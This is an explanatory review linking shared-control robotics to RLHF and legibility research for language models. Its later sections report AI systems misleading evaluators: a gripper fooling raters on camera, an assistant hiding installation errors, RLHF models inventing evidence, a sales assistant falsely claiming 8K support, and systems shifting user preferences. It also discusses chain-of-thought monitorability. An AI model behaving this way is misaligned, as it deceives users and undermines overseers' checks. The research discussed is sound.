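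Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) traced chat assistants' shortage of clarifying questions to the way people label preferences. Suppose 60% of the people who ask an ambiguous question mean one thing and 40% mean another. A direct answer to the first meaning satisfies 60% of them at once, while a clarifying question satisfies nobody until the next turn. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulated the next turn, in which each kind of user replies and gets an answer, and labelled the first response by that outcome. Wu and colleagues extended this idea to several turns and to tasks such as writing and coding.

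The problem persists in current models, as the 2026 results for GPT-5.5 and for longer reasoning showed. Both results come from narrow tasks, and neither measures how often assistants fail to ask in everyday use. Asking more questions would not always be an improvement. Ellis and colleagues deliberately built an assistant that doesn't question its users, because questions interrupt their work. Javdani and colleagues gave a similar reason ten years earlier for a robot that never asks.

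### Late adoption or reinvention

The Minecraft assistant adopted ideas from shared control late. Its paper, which Dragan co-wrote 12 years after her paper on blending, cites Dragan and Srinivasa's 2013 work and Javdani and colleagues' 2015 paper as small assistance games, with about ten possible goals or fewer, and presents a way to scale such games up. The researchers kept the idea of a hidden goal that the machine infers from the person's actions, but not the blending rule, which makes sense only when both parties control the same arm.

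Ellis and colleagues, again including Dragan, borrowed from robotics in a different way. They cite assistance games, earlier work on a robot assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment, and KnowNo, but not the two papers on shared autonomy. Their assistant doesn't estimate the user's goal, which they consider a strength because it avoids the risk of inferring the wrong one.

*CollabLLM* has the structure of an assistance game, with a user whose goal the assistant can't see and a score for the whole interaction. But Wu and colleagues justify it by the shortcomings of RLHF and relate it to methods for estimating causal effects. Since their paper came out before *AssistanceZero* outlined the same design, they more likely invented it independently than borrowed it. Cursor also seems to have reinvented its method, since even without a theory of shared control, any company that records which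 suggestions its users accept has an obvious reason to stop showing the ones they ignore.

KnowNo is an example of influence in the other direction, from language models to robots. Its robot can ask about a metal bowl because a language model has listed the two things "the bowl" might mean. The designers of Javdani and colleagues' robot had to supply its list of goals in advance.

Robotics researchers would most want to see the possible conflict between speed and control tested. Wu and colleagues measured both time and satisfaction and found no conflict, but their users were writing short documents. Ellis and colleagues' main results from people cover preference and acceptance, not how fast they solved the problem, and Cursor's published figures cover only acceptance. Such a conflict would matter most for coding agents that work alone for hours, because they take over far more of the task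 than the robot arm did.

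## Legibility: from readable motion to checkable text

People can share control with a machine more easily if they can tell what it is about to do. Roboticists call motion legible if it reveals the goal early, and language model researchers use the same word for text that a reader can follow and check. The shared word and, in one case, a similar formula are almost the only evidence that a finding about robots carried over to text.

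### Two cups on a table

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it early and confidently.

Suppose two cups stand 30 centimetres apart, each 43 centimetres from a robot's hand, and the robot has to pick up the one on the right. An observer who knows this expects the hand to go straight there. But at first, the straight path looks much like a path to the left cup. If the hand swings out to the right, an observer who doesn't know the target can rule out the left cup sooner, but the path grows from 43 to about 50 centimetres.

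To turn this into a score, Dragan and colleagues assumed that observers expect efficient movement. Their observer follows the Boltzmann choice model, with cost in place of negative reward:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − least cost from here to the goal) / exp(−least cost from the start to the goal)

The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

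legibility = sum over t of (T − t) × P(true goal | motion up to t) / sum over t of (T − t)

Here t is the time since the start and T is the total time. In the example, both cups are equally far from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. Let every 10 centimetres cost one unit. Halfway along the direct path, the hand is 21 centimetres from the right cup and 30 from the left, which gives the right cup a probability of 71%. At the same moment on the curved path, the hand is about 20 centimetres nearer to the right cup than to the left, which gives 88%. For a movement that takes four seconds, the probabilities are:

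| Seconds since the start | Weight | Direct path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 58% | 78% |
| 2 | 2 | 71% | 88% |
| 3 | 1 | 85% | 93% |

The weighted averages are 0.60 for the direct path and 0.70 for the curved one, so the curved path is more legible. But it is less predictable, because an observer who knows the goal would consider the direct path about twice as likely.

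Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments with people that the two properties can conflict. They do not always conflict. If three cups stand in a row, for example, the direct path to the middle one is also the most legible, because any curve would point towards one of its neighbours.

### The limit on exaggeration

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa had a computer search for the path with the highest legibility score. In some scenes with two goals, the search never converged, because pushing the path farther out always raised the score. The formula assumes that observers keep comparing the two goals however strange the motion looks, but real observers may decide that the robot is broken or heading somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a limit, β, on the path's cost.

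To find out how much exaggeration helps, they recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable answers. Each person watched a slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it once they felt sure which goal it was heading for. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct one scored more the earlier it came. The dot followed either the direct path or one of six exaggerated paths, with β between 10 and 320. Every path with a β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one. The average score peaked at a β of 40, and further exaggeration did not help.

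Dragan and Srinivasa expected the score to fall at the highest settings, but it did not fall significantly. People who saw the most exaggerated path either guessed at once or waited until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement was confusing. In a follow-up study, 90 people saw only the first half of a movement. They were more confident and more often right with a β of 40 than with the direct path or a β of 320. With a β of 320, they were also more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal.

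This limit serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty in RLHF. Both keep an optimizer within the region where its designers' model of people is still accurate.

The closest link between legibility research and pHRI is *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015), which tested predictable and legible motion in a task where a person and a robot worked together physically. The results suggested that both properties improved performance and increased people's trust and comfort.

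### Solutions that a weaker model can check

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines legible reasoning as reasoning that is clear and easy to check. The OpenAI team first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

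Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

To reduce this loss, Kirchner and colleagues adapted the prover-verifier game, which other researchers had proposed in 2021. One model, the prover, writes solutions. A second model, the verifier, estimates whether they are correct, and has had only about a thousandth as much computing in pretraining. The prover plays two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do. Each round of training has three steps:

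1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, then start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

An error that one verifier missed therefore becomes training data for the next. The reward also discourages convincing mistakes. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 3, 1, 0 and −2, for an average of 0.5. The first solution is wrong, so its reward is −2.5, the negative of its distance above the average. The second is right, so its reward is 0.5. The other two are below average and get −1 each, whether or not they are correct.

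In the main test with people, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. By the end of training, they could check the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The prover's accuracy in mathematics had also improved, but only by about half as much as with training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the final accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone.

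When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the answers were accurate but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better training settings might have helped in both cases. Their test covered only school mathematics, and readers given more than 45 seconds might cope better with a messy solution.

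The paper cites the robotics work, but only in one sentence about the different meanings of legibility. Kirchner and colleagues took their method from the earlier prover-verifier game and their definition of checkability from work on interactive proofs. The citation shows that they knew of the robotics research, but not that they used it.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then used a version of the prover-verifier game to train a translator that makes the solution checkable without changing its answer.

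On a test of school mathematics, the solver got 57.0% of the answers right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. A single model trained with the ordinary game got 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have scored low partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof.

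A robot can't divide its work in this way, because the same movement does the task and signals the goal. Text can be divided, but the readable solution may have little to do with the reasoning that produced the answer. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a model acted as it did, though it hardly matters to someone checking a mathematical answer, since a valid proof is enough to show that the answer is correct.

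### Measurements of written reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers train this reasoning mainly by rewarding correct answers, the kind of reward that made solutions unreadable in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues. Two groups have measured how readable this reasoning is.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's reasoning from 0 to 4 on two properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains every step the person would need to reach the same answer. In one example, the problem is to find the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. Reasoning that starts with the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but only 2 for coverage. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an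 English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

The ratings came from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the reasoning of five models on hard questions they had answered correctly. All five scored at least 97% of the maximum for legibility and 95% for coverage. The rater's comments described some passages as circular or convoluted, but no legibility score was below 2.

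These models date from 2025, so the scores are a baseline rather than a trend. Emmons and colleagues warn that changes in training or model design could make reasoning less readable. They also advise against using the scores as a training reward, because models could learn to score higher without their reasoning becoming easier to follow.

The scores may be too generous. Emmons and colleagues checked that removing steps or replacing words with nonsense lowered the scores, but they did not run a large comparison with human readers. They also acknowledge that the rater's ability determines which steps it treats as too obvious to state.

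Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, avoided this problem by using weak models as readers. They gave a weak model the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and let it finish the problem, then repeated this with longer and longer parts. Their main measure is

transfer utility = average over x of the weak model's accuracy after reading the first x% of the steps

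If the weak model is right 30% of the time after a quarter of the reasoning, 50% after half, 80% after three quarters and 90% after all of it, the transfer utility is 62.5%. This is similar in form to the robotics score, since both average an observer's success over longer and longer parts of a sequence. But Roytburg and colleagues weight every part equally and do not cite the robotics paper.

Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, more accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for transfer utility. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and ranked first for transfer utility.

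Emmons and colleagues' rater had given GPT-OSS-120B 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The two studies used different questions, and a low rank need not mean a low score. Still, a likely explanation is that a strong rater can fill in missing steps that a weak reader cannot.

Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether reasoning was correct. In mathematics, the weak models raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility. On graduate-level science questions, the researchers found no such benefit after controlling for length, probably because the weak models lacked the facts they needed.

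Preference training may do little to help, since among correct answers, the scores of two standard reward models had almost no relation to transfer utility. The tests had no human participants and left out the leading commercial models because their makers release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

### Goals, arguments and models of the observer

The two meanings of legibility differ in what the observer has to work out, and most of the other differences follow from that.

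| | Legible motion | Checkable solutions |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | Which goal the robot is heading for | Whether the solution is correct |
| Who models the observer | Designers, with a formula that assumes efficient movement | A small language model that learns from examples |
| What designers give up | A short, expected path | Some accuracy, unless another model does the rewriting |
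| What happens when optimization goes too far | People doubt that the robot is heading for either goal | The verifier accepts wrong solutions |

A robot would ideally reveal its goal at once, but a written solution that states the answer in its first line would get a high transfer utility without helping anyone check it. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the part of each solution before the answer first appeared, and the rankings changed little. They also measured how evenly the useful information is spread through the text.

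The reader of a solution also has to resist persuasion, because a wrong solution can look as tidy as a right one. Kirchner and colleagues needed the sneaky role for this reason. The robotics score, by contrast, assumes that the robot is moving towards its goal, so the observer never has to reject a misleading path.

The two groups also dealt differently with the flaws in their models of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa kept their formula and restricted the robot's motion, while Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier on the errors that had fooled it. Retraining at least partly corrects the model of the observer, but it requires problems with known answers. It also doesn't guarantee that the same things will convince the verifier and people, so Kirchner and colleagues still needed the contractors.

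### A test of the conflict in text

None of these text studies tests the main robotics finding, that a less predictable movement can be more legible. Kirchner and colleagues found a conflict between legibility and accuracy, not predictability. Roytburg and colleagues came closer when they found that longer reasoning tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68. Longer reasoning would count as less predictable under the robotics formula, which treats the most efficient path as the most predictable. But the shortest solution isn't always the one an informed reader expects, and they did not measure readers' expectations.

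An interest calculation shows what the conflict might look like. Someone saves $1,000 for two years at 5%. A reader who knows that the interest compounds expects to see 1,000 × 1.05² = 1,102.50, while one who doesn't might assume simple interest, which gives $1,100. Suppose the solution begins by explaining that the second year's interest is calculated on $1,050 rather than $1,000. The first reader learns nothing new, but the second can immediately rule out simple interest, much as the curved path rules out the other cup.

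To test this, researchers could show people solutions one line at a time. Some readers would know the method in advance and rate how expected each line was. Others would stop as soon as they were sure which of two methods the solution used. If the robotics finding holds for text, some solutions should be less expected but easier to identify early, and adding more contrast between the methods should eventually stop helping. The researchers would also have to count the errors readers caught, because readers can recognize a method without noticing mistakes in how it was applied.

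The robotics meaning applies more directly to AI agents that carry out a task in steps. For example, an assistant asked to "clean up" a report could start with an edit that makes sense only if the goal is to shorten it. A user who wanted only the grammar corrected would then have time to stop the assistant. Researchers could measure an agent's legibility as Dragan and Srinivasa did, by recording how soon people watching it can say what it is trying to do.

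## Assumptions about the person giving feedback

Whether people can follow what a machine is doing also affects what the machine can learn from them. RLHF treats people's judgements as evidence of what they want, which works only if it interprets those judgements correctly. One criticism of RLHF is that it inherited assumptions that suited a person standing next to a robot arm, and that nobody noticed when they stopped being true. This section examines that criticism through four assumptions: that raters see what happened, that their preferences reflect the total reward over a clip, that adding a near-copy of an option changes nothing important, and that all the feedback comes from one person with one stable goal.

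### Whether the rater sees what happened

Someone who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop can see the cup and the laptop, feel the arm resist, and step to one side for a better view, so it is reasonable to assume they know what the robot did.

The assumption failed when people judged robots on video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of the work by Christiano's group, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

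A chatbot's user may see even less, because the assistant may read web pages, run commands and edit files while the user sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Boltzmann choice model to this situation. The rater in this version chooses according to the reward they expect, given their beliefs about what happened, rather than the actual reward. In the formalism of Jeon and colleagues, these beliefs serve as the grounding function, which links the person's choice to what the machine did.

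In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics software and can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose a working installation is worth 2, skipping it is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −1. A failure with a hidden error is worth −3, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Half of all attempts fail. A user who sees such a log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so the user values it at 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3.

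| What the assistant does | Actual average value | Average value as it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tries and hides any errors | −0.50 | 0.85 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.30 |

Training on this user's comparisons would favour hiding the errors unless the user suspects a hidden failure more than a third of the time. In that case, an empty log looks worse to the user than a visible error.

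Lang and colleagues call this fault "deceptive inflation" and the opposite fault "overjustification", in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, for instance by filling the log with details that the user doesn't want to read. Assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater, they prove that the behaviour that looks best to the rater must have at least one of these faults if it isn't actually the best. The result also applies to DPO, because leaving out the reward model doesn't let the rater see any more of what happened.

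RLHF works better when the algorithm accounts for what the rater can see and believes, but it can still fail. In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that modelled the rater's beliefs found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one success to luck. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user would mind that setting. The algorithm was also given the rater's exact beliefs, which developers wouldn't normally know.

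### Convincing answers and correct answers

In the best-known experiment with human raters, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF and asked people to check the models' answers. The raters had three minutes to check an answer about a text of around 5,000 tokens and ten minutes to check a computer program.

After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. For questions about texts, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the texts, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

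Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward models were never given the text that the questions were about, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The language model was given such a short extract that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. It could hardly learn to be correct, so its main way to get reward was to be persuasive.

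They reran one of the three set-ups with the full texts, a newer model and written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two set-ups.

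This critique greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It gives less support to the assumption that raters see what happened, because a reward model that never sees the text is an extreme case of a rater with a partial view. The two sets of results suggest that a partial view makes misleading answers possible but not inevitable. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users rather than paid annotators.

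### Rating an answer after its consequences

A user can read every word of an answer and still not know how well the advice will work out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with assistants that recommend products, restaurants and courses. In the shopping test, the assistant had access to the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, and buying nothing scored 0. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

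With ordinary RLHF, the customer rated the assistant at the end of the conversation. Customer satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell below zero. In one conversation, a trained model told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the three televisions had it, although none did.

Liang and colleagues address this by simulating the purchase and showing the rater how it turned out before asking for a rating. The simulation must not depend on what the assistant told the customer, or the assistant could improve its ratings by raising false hopes. With this change, both satisfaction and actual value rose. The model also answered more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a general test of common misconceptions, while the model trained with ordinary RLHF became less truthful than before training.

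Language models played the customers during training, but a study with human users also found gains in satisfaction and actual value. The method suits questions with a checkable outcome, such as whether a television has a certain resolution. The results of career advice would be much harder to simulate. Unlike the white lines in the gripper video, the remedy changes when people judge and not just what they can see.

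### Whether people judge by adding up reward

In the 2017 experiments with video clips, the probability that a person chooses a clip is assumed to depend on the total reward during the clip. This assumption is natural for a robot arm that carries a cup from a cabinet to a table, because height and tilt matter at every moment and can be added up, and because every path begins and ends in the same place.

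Clips of one or two seconds can start and end anywhere. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a speeding car. One ends just before the car hits a wall, and the other shows the car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it leaves out the crash, but most people would prefer the second.

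Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. If every action has a predictable result, then

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the clip + best total from the end)

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step it takes and starts five steps from its destination, so the best possible total is −5. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. But the best remaining total is −3 after the first clip and −7 after the second. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. Replacing reward with negative regret in the formula raises the predicted probability of choosing the first clip to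 98%.

The two models also treat luck differently. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was a poor decision, so the clip has positive regret.

To test whether regret or total reward better explains people's preferences, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a van-driving game and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the choices people made (average loss 0.57), compared with 54% for the total-reward model (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Regret fit better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. With enough data, both models led to nearly ideal driving, while with less data, regret succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which otherwise did worse than driving at random.

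### What regret changes for language models

When people compare single answers to the same prompt, it makes no difference whether they are assumed to judge by total reward or by regret. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) explains that this is because both answers start from the same prompt and the task ends when the answer does. Suppose two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, and the best possible answer would have a reward of 3. Their regrets are 1 and 2. The difference is 1 either way, so both models predict that people will choose the better answer 73% of the time. The preference formula in DPO is therefore a special case of both models. The assumption of total reward, which came from the robot experiments, became harmless when developers moved from comparing clips to comparing complete answers.

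In conversations with several turns, RLHF usually scores each reply on its own, as if nothing happened afterwards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, argue that this makes more sense if raters judge by regret. Each score then already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the system is right to pick the highest-scoring reply each time. The same code works under both interpretations of the scores, which may explain why a poor model of how people judge produced good assistants.

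However, this defence works only if raters can foresee the rest of the conversation. *SP3O* (2026) objects that they may be unable to in complicated environments. Evidence on clarifying questions supports this objection, since raters often undervalue a question that would help one turn later. Developers could change how people judge instead of changing the formula, an option that *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores.

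Another risk, in tasks that can take a variable number of steps, is that comparing the total reward of equally long clips can't show whether the system should finish. If the van gained 1 point per step instead of losing 1, both clips' totals would rise by the same amount and the comparisons would come out the same, but the van would now earn the most by never arriving. In simulations, Knox and colleagues found that a learned reward function often introduced an arbitrary bias towards ending the task or avoiding its end. This could be a problem for an AI agent that decides when its work is done, but not for a chatbot that gives one answer.

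Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested RePO, a regret-based alternative to DPO, in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. DPO measures how much more likely the trained model is to produce an answer than the starting model was. RePO also compares how likely the trained model and the model that wrote the answer would each be to continue it in the same way. This comparison matters when developers train a model on answers that other models wrote.

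A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6% on AlpacaEval 2 after training with RePO, compared with 23.9% after DPO. But KTO, a method based on the psychology of gains and losses, reached 34.7%, and it beat RePO on Arena-Hard by 30.4% to 27.1%. These results are a good reason to try alternatives to DPO, but they don't show that people judge by regret. The preferences for the general tests were synthetic, and those for mathematics ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

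### Near-copies of an option

Luce's axiom, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, fails when a new option is nearly identical to an existing one.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, illustrate this with paths around an obstacle. Suppose one path goes left, one goes right, and both are equally good. The Boltzmann choice model gives each a probability of 50%. If two more equally good paths are added that are nearly identical to the one on the right, the model gives each of the four paths 25%, so the chance of going left falls by half. But someone with no preference between left and right would have little reason to go left less often.

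Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of paths similar to it. In the example, the left path keeps a weight of 1 and each path on the right gets a third. The total weight on the right is also 1, so the chance of going left stays at 50%. In practice, similarity is a matter of degree, and LESS measures it by how close two paths' features are.

To compare the models, Bobu and colleagues asked one group of people to choose between two good paths, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 people chose between the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, while LESS predicted that the share would stay at 47.5%. In the experiment, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The group was too small to show that adding similar paths has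 no effect.

This assumption was never well suited to robots. Luce described choices among separate options, while a robot arm can move along infinitely many paths, most of which have close neighbours. The problem especially affects demonstrations and pushes, because the formula compares what the person did with everything else they could have done. If many similar paths crowd one part of the space, the robot misjudges how informative a choice from that part is. Bobu and colleagues also tried LESS on a real seven-joint arm and found that it made learning from demonstrations more robust.

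*RLHF and IIA* (2023) makes the same criticism of language model training. IIA stands for "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the economists' name for the property. The paper's example is a choice between the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" should not make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but the models behind RLHF imply that it does.

How much harm this causes depends on how many options people see at once. Suppose people choose between "dog", "cat" and a synonym for "cat". Half prefer "dog", and the other half prefer a cat but don't mind which word describes it. "Dog" then gets 50% of the votes and the other two get 25% each. To fit these figures, the reward model has to give "dog" a reward 0.69 higher than "cat", since e^0.69 is about 2. It would then predict that "dog" beats "cat" 67% of the time in a direct comparison, even though people are evenly split.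 Training would push the language model towards "dog" only because the other answer appeared in two versions.

When people compare two messages at a time, each pair splits evenly, so all three messages get the same reward. Standard RLHF therefore avoids this error by asking about pairs. Ziegler and colleagues, however, asked people to pick the best of four texts, which allows the error. If three of the four are nearly identical, the people who prefer that kind of text split their choices among the three, and the fourth looks better than it is.

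Researchers could measure the effect by asking one group to choose between two chatbot answers and another group to choose among those two and a paraphrase of one. If the unparaphrased answer keeps its share of the votes, the standard formula is wrong for that choice. In that case, developers who collect choices among several answers should group the near-copies first.

### Many raters in place of one user

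A robot that learns from pushes usually learns the preferences of the one person pushing it. Bıyık and Sadigh likewise fitted a separate reward function to each participant. Developers of language models mostly fit one reward model to the answers of many raters, but they still use a formula that assumes the answers come from one person.

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues examined the effect of hidden context, their term for anything that influences feedback but is missing from the training data, such as who gave it. Suppose a user asks for a noodle recipe, and a reward model scores one version with peanuts and one without. For 90% of people, peanuts make the dish slightly better, adding 1 point of value. The other 10% are allergic, and for them peanuts subtract 50 points. If everyone chooses accurately, the version with peanuts wins 90% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it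 2.2 points higher. But averaged over everyone, peanuts change the dish's value by 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1 points. Comparisons record how many people prefer each option, not how much it matters to them. A robot that cooked for only one person would learn about any allergy from that person's choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this kind of training ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. If raters compare every pair equally often, the option that wins the largest share of its comparisons ranks first. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 55% of comparisons against each of the others. B wins only 45% against A but all of its comparisons against C, for an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most raters prefer A to B. If raters had not been asked about C, the model would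 have put A first.

That result isn't necessarily bad, since nobody ranks B last. But few developers intend to choose a voting rule, and the outcome can depend on which answers they happen to include. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range would show developers that people disagree.

Giving all raters the same written standard is another way to approximate a single rater. Lang and colleagues assume one evaluator with fixed goals, and justify this by citing cases where a policy, a constitution or a model specification guides the choices. A shared standard makes raters more consistent, but it replaces their preferences with those of whoever wrote it. It also wouldn't help with the recipe unless it mentioned allergies.

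### Preferences that change

How people want a robot to carry a cup is unlikely to change during a half-hour experiment. But someone who uses an assistant every day for years may come to want different things, partly because of the assistant. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues argued that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing what its users want.

Suppose a student asks an assistant for help with essays, at first wanting to learn to write them alone. The assistant writes complete drafts instead, and after a year the student prefers that. The assistant did badly by the student's original standard but well by the new one. Training on the latest ratings would reward the assistant for the change in preference, while using only the earliest ratings would ignore any good reasons the student had for changing their mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways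 of defining what the system should aim for, and found that each either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

This complicates the case for asking people after the event. Liang and colleagues' mathematical model gives the user a single, fixed set of preferences. That is reasonable for someone buying a television, whose need for a certain resolution doesn't depend on the conversation. In the student example, a later rating would be better informed, but the assistant would also have had more time to influence it.

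In a long-term test, researchers could ask people at the start how they want to use an assistant, assign them to assistants trained on immediate or delayed ratings, and repeat the question months later. The researchers would need a third group without an assistant, because people's preferences also change for other reasons. They could measure a change this way and still not know whether it was for the better.

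### What came from robots, and who noticed

Only two of these assumptions depend on a person being physically present with the robot. Someone next to the arm can usually see what it does, and the person holding it is usually the one it should serve. Researchers gave up the first condition when they moved from touch to video, and developers gave up the second when they pooled many raters' answers. Developers kept the formulas that relied on these assumptions, though neither assumption is sound for language models.

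The other two assumptions came from elsewhere. Adding up reward is standard in control theory, and Lambert, Gilbert and Zick have warned about the assumptions that came with it. The treatment of near-copies comes from Luce's work on choice. Bobu and colleagues introduced LESS because that treatment did not suit robots. Developers of language models would probably have adopted both assumptions even if nobody had used them for robots.

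The word "unnoticed" is also inaccurate. OpenAI described the gripper in the same post that announced the method. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their formula assumes people don't care when things happen within a clip, and suggested alternatives. Critics of Luce's axiom had pointed out the problem with duplicates long before either field used the axiom. Lang and colleagues cite a 2023 review of RLHF's limitations that already discussed raters with a partial view. By 2026, *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* described total reward and regret as the two mainstream models of preference.

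Roboticists supplied some of the strongest criticism of these assumptions, which they are said to have passed on unexamined. Anca Dragan co-wrote the papers on LESS and on raters with a partial view, and the 2023 paper on regret. Jaime Fisac co-wrote the papers on LESS and on rating with hindsight.

A fairer criticism is that developers kept the simple formula after others had published its faults. They had some good reasons. The formula takes few resources to use and works well for single answers, while the alternatives often require information that is hard to get, such as what a rater believes or how a conversation will end. Those reasons are weakest for AI agents that work out of sight, take many steps and serve people whose needs differ.
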